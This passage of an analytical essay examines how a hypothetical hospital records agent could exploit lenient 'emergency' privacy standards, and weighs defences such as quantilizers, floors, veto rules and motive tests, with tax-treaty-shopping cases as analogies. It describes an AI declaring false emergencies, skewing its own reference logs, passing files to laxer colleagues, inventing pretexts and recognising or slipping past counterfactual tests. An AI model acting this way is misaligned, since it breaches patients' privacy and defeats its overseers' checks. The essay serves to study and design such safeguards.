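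Whether making the act rare is enough depends on how much harm one instance does. Taylor shows that when p is 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. This is reassuring if ordinary behaviour is very safe. But if staff release a file that ruins a patient's life once in a thousand requests, the agent could still do so once in a hundred, which is too often.

The hospital can get more protection by choosing the ordinary distribution carefully. In the earlier weekly figures, honest staff declared 48 of the 50 real emergencies and 2 of the 950 ordinary requests. Suppose the quantilizer uses a separate distribution for each kind of request, based on what staff do when they know the facts. With p at 0.1, it makes at most 20 false declarations a week on average, far below the break-even point of 144. It also declares all 50 real emergencies, since declarations fill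 the entire top tenth of the distribution for emergencies. Patients gain 50 × 3 − 20 = 130 units a week, nearly as much as the 142 from honest staff. But the agent must not control the facts that determine which distribution it uses.

Repetition weakens the protection, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose something terrible happens only if three particular requests all go through as emergencies. If staff choose independently, the chance is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the agent quantilizes each request separately, the chance is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher. Quantilizing the three choices as a single plan would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but the agent would need an ordinary distribution over whole plans.

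Carey's theoretical guarantee requires ordinary behaviour to be good enough on average, and it works best when the stated goal tends to overstate the agent's performance. Tests of the idea have had mixed results. Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading goals, including a pinball game in which a program could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than full optimizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat simple imitation only at making a figure hop, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. If an agent's ordinary distribution comes from people's behaviour, a hospital might reasonably ask whether it would be better off just copying the people.

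A method similar to the quantilizer, but looser, penalises an AI model during training for departing from a reference model's behaviour. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with automated checkers that make mistakes, points out that such a penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction. The penalty guarantees that cheating stays rare only if the reference model rarely cheats and the limit on change is small. Raising the rate of emergencies from 1 percent to 10 percent is a change of only about 0.2 bits by the usual measure, so a seemingly strict limit could easily allow it.

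Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that weaker optimization probably isn't worthwhile, because it makes an agent worse at everything. The paper also discusses limiting how far ahead an agent plans, and cites experiments in which this prevented language-model agents from using multi-step plans to cheat. A records agent that never looked beyond the current request would have no reason to let the laboratory fail in order to get a looser standard later. But a short horizon wouldn't stop it from declaring a false emergency, because it would benefit from that immediately.

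### When the agent shapes what is ordinary

This assumes that the ordinary distribution doesn't change. Suppose instead that the hospital updates it every month from its own logs, and that the agent handles every request. In the first month, emergencies are 1 percent of the distribution, so the agent chooses them 10 percent of the time. In the second month, they are 10 percent of the distribution, so they fill the agent's entire top tenth and it chooses only emergencies.

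Engineers use this kind of feedback deliberately. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* analyses a search method that repeatedly samples solutions, keeps the top-scoring percentage and shifts the sampling distribution towards them. Each round limits the search much as a quantilizer does, but repeating the rounds produces an optimizer.

The feedback is weaker if the agent supplies only some of the entries. Let w be its share of the log, and suppose that staff supply the rest and still choose emergencies 1 percent of the time. If b is the share of emergencies in this month's distribution, then as long as b is below 0.1 the next month's share is

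10wb + 0.01(1 − w).

With w at 5 percent, b settles at 1.9 percent and the agent declares an emergency 19 percent of the time, nearly twice the original limit. Once w passes about 9 percent, b climbs until the agent declares an emergency every time. A hospital could therefore run a safe trial with a few requests, expand it, and lose the protection without changing the agent.

Leaving the agent's own choices out of the log would stop this loop. The agent could still change what staff do, for example by suggesting "emergency" whenever somebody opens a form, or by causing real emergencies that staff then record honestly. The hospital could avoid both problems by using only records from before the agent arrived, but those would go out of date. After a flood or an epidemic, an old distribution with 1 percent emergencies would hold the agent to 10 percent even if half of its requests were real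 emergencies.

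## Floors, strictest-context rules and tests of motive

Even with fines and limits on search, an act that scores 20 is permissible if the agent gets into the emergency context. The hospital could instead let the agent declare any purpose free of charge, but change what a declaration achieves.

### A minimum for every context

A floor f is a minimum score that applies everywhere. The rule then permits act a in context c only if q(a) reaches both s(c) and f. The agent still looks for the loosest context, so the effective standard is

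max(m, f).

With a floor of 50, the hospital's three standards become 80, 60 and 50. If the agent declares an emergency and picks an act that scores 50, patients lose 30 points of protection instead of 60. The floor limits the loss without anyone having to find out whether the emergency is real. It also covers contexts the hospital has overlooked and a cleverer agent might find.

The floor can do harm in real emergencies, because it forbids any disclosure that scores from 20 up to 50, even one that would save an unconscious patient. The hospital could exempt such patients from the floor, but the exemption would itself be a context with a standard of 20, and the agent would have the same reason as before to get into it.

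A floor does the least damage when no real purpose deserves a lower standard. In the records example, that means a floor of 20. It would catch a blank that the software reads as zero, but it wouldn't restrain an agent that declares false emergencies. Floors work better against errors spread over many contexts. In the earlier example with 100 contexts, the lowest written standard averaged 24.5, so a floor of 35 would raise the agent's standard by about ten points. Yet on average, fewer than one of those contexts deserves a standard below 35. The hospital could set this floor without knowing which standards were mistakes, as long as it knew roughly how low a correct one could be.

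Since a floor on each act doesn't limit the total, a file that many people request needs a second floor for its overall exposure.

### Any one permits, or all must

The hospital could also require every context on some list K to permit the act. An act passes only if q(a) reaches every standard on the list, so the effective standard is the highest of them:

max s(c), taken over every c in K.

If K contains research, routine service and emergency, the effective standard is 80, and the agent gains nothing by declaring an emergency. The doctor with the unconscious patient also faces a standard of 80, so the emergency row of the hospital's table now has no effect. A rule that requires k approvals gives the k-th lowest standard, so requiring approval under two of the three contexts would give everyone a standard of 60.

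This assumes that each context applies its standard without error. If reviewers sometimes misjudge an act, the number of contexts also matters. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways of arranging fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one of several units approves it. Suppose 20 contexts judge each act independently, and each clears a bad act 5 percent of the time and a good act 90 percent of the time.

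| Rule | Bad act passes | Good act passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 permits (polyarchy) | 64% | almost 100% |
| At least 10 of 20 permit | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| All 20 must permit (hierarchy) | almost 0% | 12% |
| Any of these, if the contexts always agree | 5% | 90% |

The 64 percent is 1 − 0.95²⁰ and the 12 percent is 0.9²⁰. Fairly reliable reviewers produce a bad system under either extreme rule, whereas requiring ten approvals leads to hardly any mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later worked out the best level of consensus for a committee in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* concludes that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually inefficient.

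The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which all 20 contexts share the same errors and checking all of them is no better than checking one. Real contexts probably fall between this extreme and fully independent errors.

Vetoes also waste information. Arbuzov simulated employers with three interviewers each, who either averaged their scores or each held a veto. With vetoes, hiring in effect depended on the lowest of the three noisy scores, and the people hired were 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points less likely to succeed than with averaging. However, employers using vetoes needed only about 1.45 interviews per applicant instead of three, because they could stop at the first refusal.

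If the hospital has to choose between the two extreme rules, the better choice depends on what share of proposals are good. When a wrongly permitted act is as harmful as a wrongly blocked one, "any one permits" does better on the figures above as long as more than about 42 percent of proposals are good. Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible, which may well be right for companies choosing investments. But they also point out that an organisation's structure affects which projects it has to choose from, and this matters more when an optimizer writes the proposals. If the records agent learns that bad acts pass 64 percent of the time, it will propose more of them, and the share of good proposals may drop well below 42 percent.

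Someone also has to decide which contexts are on the list. If the agent decides, it can list only the emergency context, which makes the maximum 20. If anybody may add a context, a rival department can stop the agent's work by adding one with a standard of 100. The most defensible list contains the purposes the act will really serve. If both billing and the unauthorised study had counted in the earlier billing scheme, the whole scheme would have needed 80 each for privacy and consent, but it scored only 20 on each. Such a list works only if someone other than the agent establishes what the files are for.

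### The strictest context entered

A hospital could also make standards sticky, so that the agent must meet the highest standard of any context it has entered so far in a piece of work. Changing contexts can then raise the agent's standard but never lower it. If the agent starts in research, where the standard is 80, and declares an emergency halfway through, where the standard is 20, it must still meet 80.

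The agent's standard can therefore never drop below that of the context it started in, and it stays at that level if the agent never moves. The effective standard is then the lowest s(c) among the contexts in which the agent can *start*. This is a real protection if the hospital assigns the first context, but an agent that picks its own declares an emergency at the outset, never enters research, and works under a standard of 20 as before. The rule even discourages the agent from admitting later that the work has become research, because it would then be held to a standard of 80 from that point on.

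Real changes of circumstance cause the opposite problem. Suppose a patient in a study collapses, and the agent preparing the research file must now send the patient's history to a doctor. The agent still has to meet the standard of 80. If the patient had collapsed before joining the study, the agent would have had to meet only 20. The patient's needs are the same in both cases, and only the order of events differs. An independent doctor could be allowed to lift the stricter standard, but the protection would then depend on the agent having no influence over that doctor.

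The hospital must also decide whether the history attaches to the agent or to the file. If it attaches to the agent, a second agent with a clean record can take over the file. But attaching it to the file means that one research project could hold that file to 80 for the rest of the patient's life.

Companies can also choose whose record counts when a tax rule has a time limit. The United Nations' *Proposed General Anti-avoidance Rule* (2017), a draft commentary on tax treaties, describes a cleaning firm with a contract for 180 working days in a foreign country. The treaty lets that country tax the firm's business there only if the firm works there more than 183 days in a year. After 150 days, the firm and its customer negotiate another 90, and the firm hands the extension to its subsidiary. The customer gets 270 days of service, but the firm and its subsidiary each claim to be under the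 limit. A rule that counted days by contract would catch this, but the draft instead bases the decision on why the firm brought in the subsidiary.

### Moving for the sake of the standard

Under a motive test, a change of context doesn't count if the agent made it to obtain the new standard. The agent's account of its motives is poor evidence, so it helps to test whether the agent would have entered the new context if the standards had been equal.

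Let g be what the agent gains from the looser standard, and let b be its net gain from everything else about the move. The agent moves when b + g is greater than zero. Under a test of motive, the new standard applies only if the agent would have moved anyway, which means that b alone is greater than zero. The effective standard is therefore the loosest among those of the agent's original context and the contexts it would have entered anyway.

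If filling in the emergency form lowers the records agent's payoff by 1 and the looser standard raises it by 60, then b is −1 and g is 60. The agent would not have declared an emergency for any other reason, so the standard stays at 80. When an ambulance brings in a patient and the agent's duties take it to the emergency room, b is positive and the standard is 20. Unlike a floor or a veto, the test leaves the emergency standard intact for the cases the hospital intended it for. Because the test covers only the agent's reasons, the hospital still has to check that there is an emergency. The test also differs from fixing the context as if the agent had not acted, because it removes only the difference between the standards and still takes account of what the agent would do without that difference.

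Under the test, an agent that deliberately causes an emergency to get the standard can't use that standard, which leaves the patients in the same difficulty as in the case of the sabotaged laboratory.

### Treaty shopping

Tax law has the most experience with tests of this kind. When a company pays interest or dividends to an owner abroad, its country often keeps part of the payment as a withholding tax. Two countries may agree by treaty to reduce that tax for each other's residents. Treaty shopping means getting such a reduction through a country where one doesn't really belong, for instance by setting up a subsidiary there that exists only on paper.

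*Optimal tax routing* treats the world's tax systems as a transport network and computes the route that lets a multinational bring its profits home at the lowest tax. That tax is almost literally a minimum over the contexts the company can reach. On average, treaty shopping could reduce the tax burden on dividends sent home by about 6 percentage points.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, set out a minimum standard against treaty shopping in *Preventing the Granting of Treaty Benefits in Inappropriate Circumstances* (2015). The standard applies to every country in its project against tax avoidance and works as a floor under treaties that otherwise differ. Countries have mostly met it with the principal purpose test. Cohen (2026) reports in *Crystals and Mud in International Taxation* that more than 2,300 treaties have gained this test since 2015.

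Under the test, a country may refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The taxpayer can still keep the benefit by establishing that granting it would fit the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions. The United Nations draft explains that the benefit need not be the only or dominant purpose, and that a taxpayer can't avoid the rule merely by asserting some other aim.

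Most of the draft's examples come from the OECD's commentary. In one, a company owns shares in a business in another country, which taxes the dividends at 25 percent because the two countries have no tax treaty. After the dividends are declared but before they are paid, the company assigns the right to receive them to a bank in a third country, whose treaty with the taxing country reduces the tax to zero. Unless other facts explain the deal, the company was treaty shopping, and the tax authority may refuse the benefit.

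In another example, a manufacturer wants a factory abroad to reduce its costs. It finds three equally suitable countries and picks the only one that has a treaty with its home country. Asking what the firm would have chosen under equal standards gives no clear answer, since without the treaty it might have picked any of the three. The commentary allows the treaty benefit because the firm was mainly expanding its business and because treaties exist partly to attract such investment.

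In a third example, a company fails the counterfactual test but still gets the benefit. It owns 24 percent of a foreign firm and buys another 1 percent, primarily because the treaty gives a lower tax rate to owners of 25 percent or more. The commentary allows this because the threshold is arbitrary and the company has genuinely met it. The cleaning firm could likewise have stopped at 180 days just to stay under the limit. It went wrong by using a subsidiary to do more than the limit allowed.

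The hospital's rule would need a second step too if the hospital wanted agents to change context. For example, if it set a lower standard for a secure reading room to draw researchers there, a researcher who went only for the lower standard would be doing what the hospital had hoped. This doesn't apply to emergencies, because no hospital wants its staff to have more of them.

### A debt that changed hands

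In *Burlington*, a company in the Cayman Islands had a claim to about £90.7 million in interest from the collapsed British arm of the bank Lehman Brothers. Britain would probably withhold 20 percent in tax, which the company had no way to recover. It sold the claim through a broker for £82.4 million. The buyer, Burlington Loan Management, paid £83.55 million. It was resident in Ireland, whose treaty with Britain exempted such interest from British tax. The exemption didn't apply if one of the main purposes of anyone concerned with the sale was "to take advantage of" it.

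The exemption was worth £18.1 million to Burlington. Without it, Burlington would have received £72.6 million and lost about £11 million on the purchase. In the notation above, b was −11 and g was 18, so Burlington would not have bought the claim at that price if the tax had been the same for everyone.

Burlington beat HMRC, Britain's tax authority, in two tribunals and then in the Court of Appeal (*The Commissioners for HMRC v Burlington Loan Management DAC*, 2026). The court was willing to assume that reclaiming the tax was one of Burlington's main purposes. But it held that taking advantage of a treaty means using it contrary to its object and purpose, and this treaty was meant to let Irish residents receive British interest without paying British tax. Burlington was a long-established Irish business that had acquired an interest in 443 claims against the same bank, and it had bargained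 with the seller at arm's length. If the seller had created an Irish subsidiary to collect the interest and pass it back, the exemption would "plainly" have been lost.

A counterfactual test always requires choosing a starting point, and much depended on that choice here. HMRC started from the seller keeping the claim, in which case Britain would have collected £18.1 million, while the court started from an Irish company owning it, in which case Britain had already agreed to collect nothing. Even if taxes are assumed to be equal, the outcome is uncertain, because Burlington would have offered less and the seller might not have accepted.

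The court's choice makes sense for a treaty meant to move capital between two countries rather than to protect British tax revenue. It would be a poor model for the hospital, whose standards exist to protect patients' privacy. The seller could not get the exemption itself, but by selling to someone who could, it received nearly £10 million more than it would probably have had by waiting. A records agent held to 80 could similarly pass its files to a colleague who works legitimately at 20.

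The seller also passed the test partly through ignorance. Its liquidators knew that some buyers could avoid the tax, but when they agreed the terms they didn't know who the buyer was or why it could pay so much. They therefore could not have had the purpose of using the Irish treaty. This seems fair to the liquidators, who wanted the best price. But an optimizer could create the same ignorance deliberately by telling an assistant to find the fastest permissible method and not explain it.

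### How uncertain is the test?

Critics have long complained that nobody can predict the result of a purpose test. *Principal Purpose Test Needs Time* quotes a 1999 US Senate report that called the tests in one proposed treaty "subjective, vague". Weber (2017) notes an argument that the words "reasonable to conclude" could conflict with the European Union's principle of legal certainty.

Cohen thinks the complaint is overstated, because vague standards tend to become rules as courts decide cases. Drivers learn little from a law against driving at an unreasonable speed at first, but they learn more once a judge has ruled that 80 miles an hour was too fast and 70 was not. Courts have had little time to clarify the principal purpose test in this way. Bennett Jones' *Jared Mackey and Wade Ritchie Analyze the SC Lowy Case* (2025) reports that an Indian decision is understood to be the world's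 first on the test.

Older tests give less reason for optimism. The British treaty with Ireland dates from 1976, and half a century later, in *Burlington*, the Court of Appeal still left open how to identify a main purpose. In a 2021 case about a family betting business that moved to Gibraltar, the court held that avoiding betting duty was a main purpose of the move, even though the family did it to save the business. The Supreme Court later reversed that decision on other grounds. In the 1960s, another judge thought it "an abuse of language" to say that a dealer who counts on a tax rule when setting a price is buying to obtain a tax advantage. The *Burlington* judges found these approaches hard to reconcile and didn't need to choose between them. The law firm RPC, in *HMRC's appeal dismissed*, called this a missed opportunity. Ropes & Gray's *Court of Appeal delivers clarity* points to a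 purpose test in British law from 1996, which taxpayers and HMRC have come to apply in opposite ways.

Cohen's other reason for calm is that no international court decides these cases, so each country interprets the test for itself, and Cohen expects some to read it narrowly to attract multinational companies. This reason is more worrying for anyone who wants the test to restore a standard, because a company that can choose where to invest can then choose who will judge its motives, much as the records agent could choose its privacy officer.

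### Arranging a reason to be there

An agent can also pass a motive test by giving itself another reason for the move. The United Nations draft allows treaty benefits to a regional office in a country with many treaties if the office has its own staff, does real work and bears real risks, unless other facts point to a tax motive. In the Indian case, a Luxembourg company owned by Cayman Islands entities won its treaty benefits. TaxTMI's *Luxembourg Firm Wins India Tax Treaty Benefits Despite Cayman Ties* reports that the company had shown a tax residency certificate, tax returns, operating expenses and investments outside India. A company that wanted to pass the test would know to arrange these things, though nothing suggests that this one arranged them for that purpose.

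Real activity doesn't always persuade a court. International Tax Review's *US court defers to competent authority’s judgment* describes how Starr, a company domiciled in Switzerland, sought relief under the US-Swiss treaty. Starr argued that it couldn't be a treaty shopper because its owners were largely Swiss or American, but the court rejected that argument and deferred to the tax authority.

Suppose the records agent volunteers for a permanent role in the emergency room. The role brings extra work, which the agent counts as a loss of 200, but it also gives the agent real duties there, so b is positive for every later visit. If the looser standard is worth 600 on each file, the first file more than makes up for that loss. The motive test then works as a one-time fixed charge, which won't deter the agent when the stakes are high.

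The hospital could apply the test to the earlier decision and ask whether the agent would have volunteered if the standards had been equal. This is the right question, but an agent that plans ahead can start before the hospital's records begin, or wait until it has a plausible reason. Looking further back also puts innocent people under suspicion. A nurse who moved to the emergency room ten years ago, partly because there was less paperwork, shouldn't have to justify the move each time a patient arrives.

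Because the agent is software, the hospital could test the counterfactual by running a copy in a simulated hospital where every context has a standard of 80, and counting how often it still declares an emergency. An agent that declares emergencies only to get the lower standard would stop, unless it recognised the test. But if training had rewarded fast work, and the agent had always worked fastest in emergencies, it might have come to prefer emergencies for their own sake. It would then declare as many in the simulation as before and pass the test honestly, but keep working under the standard of 20 in the real hospital.
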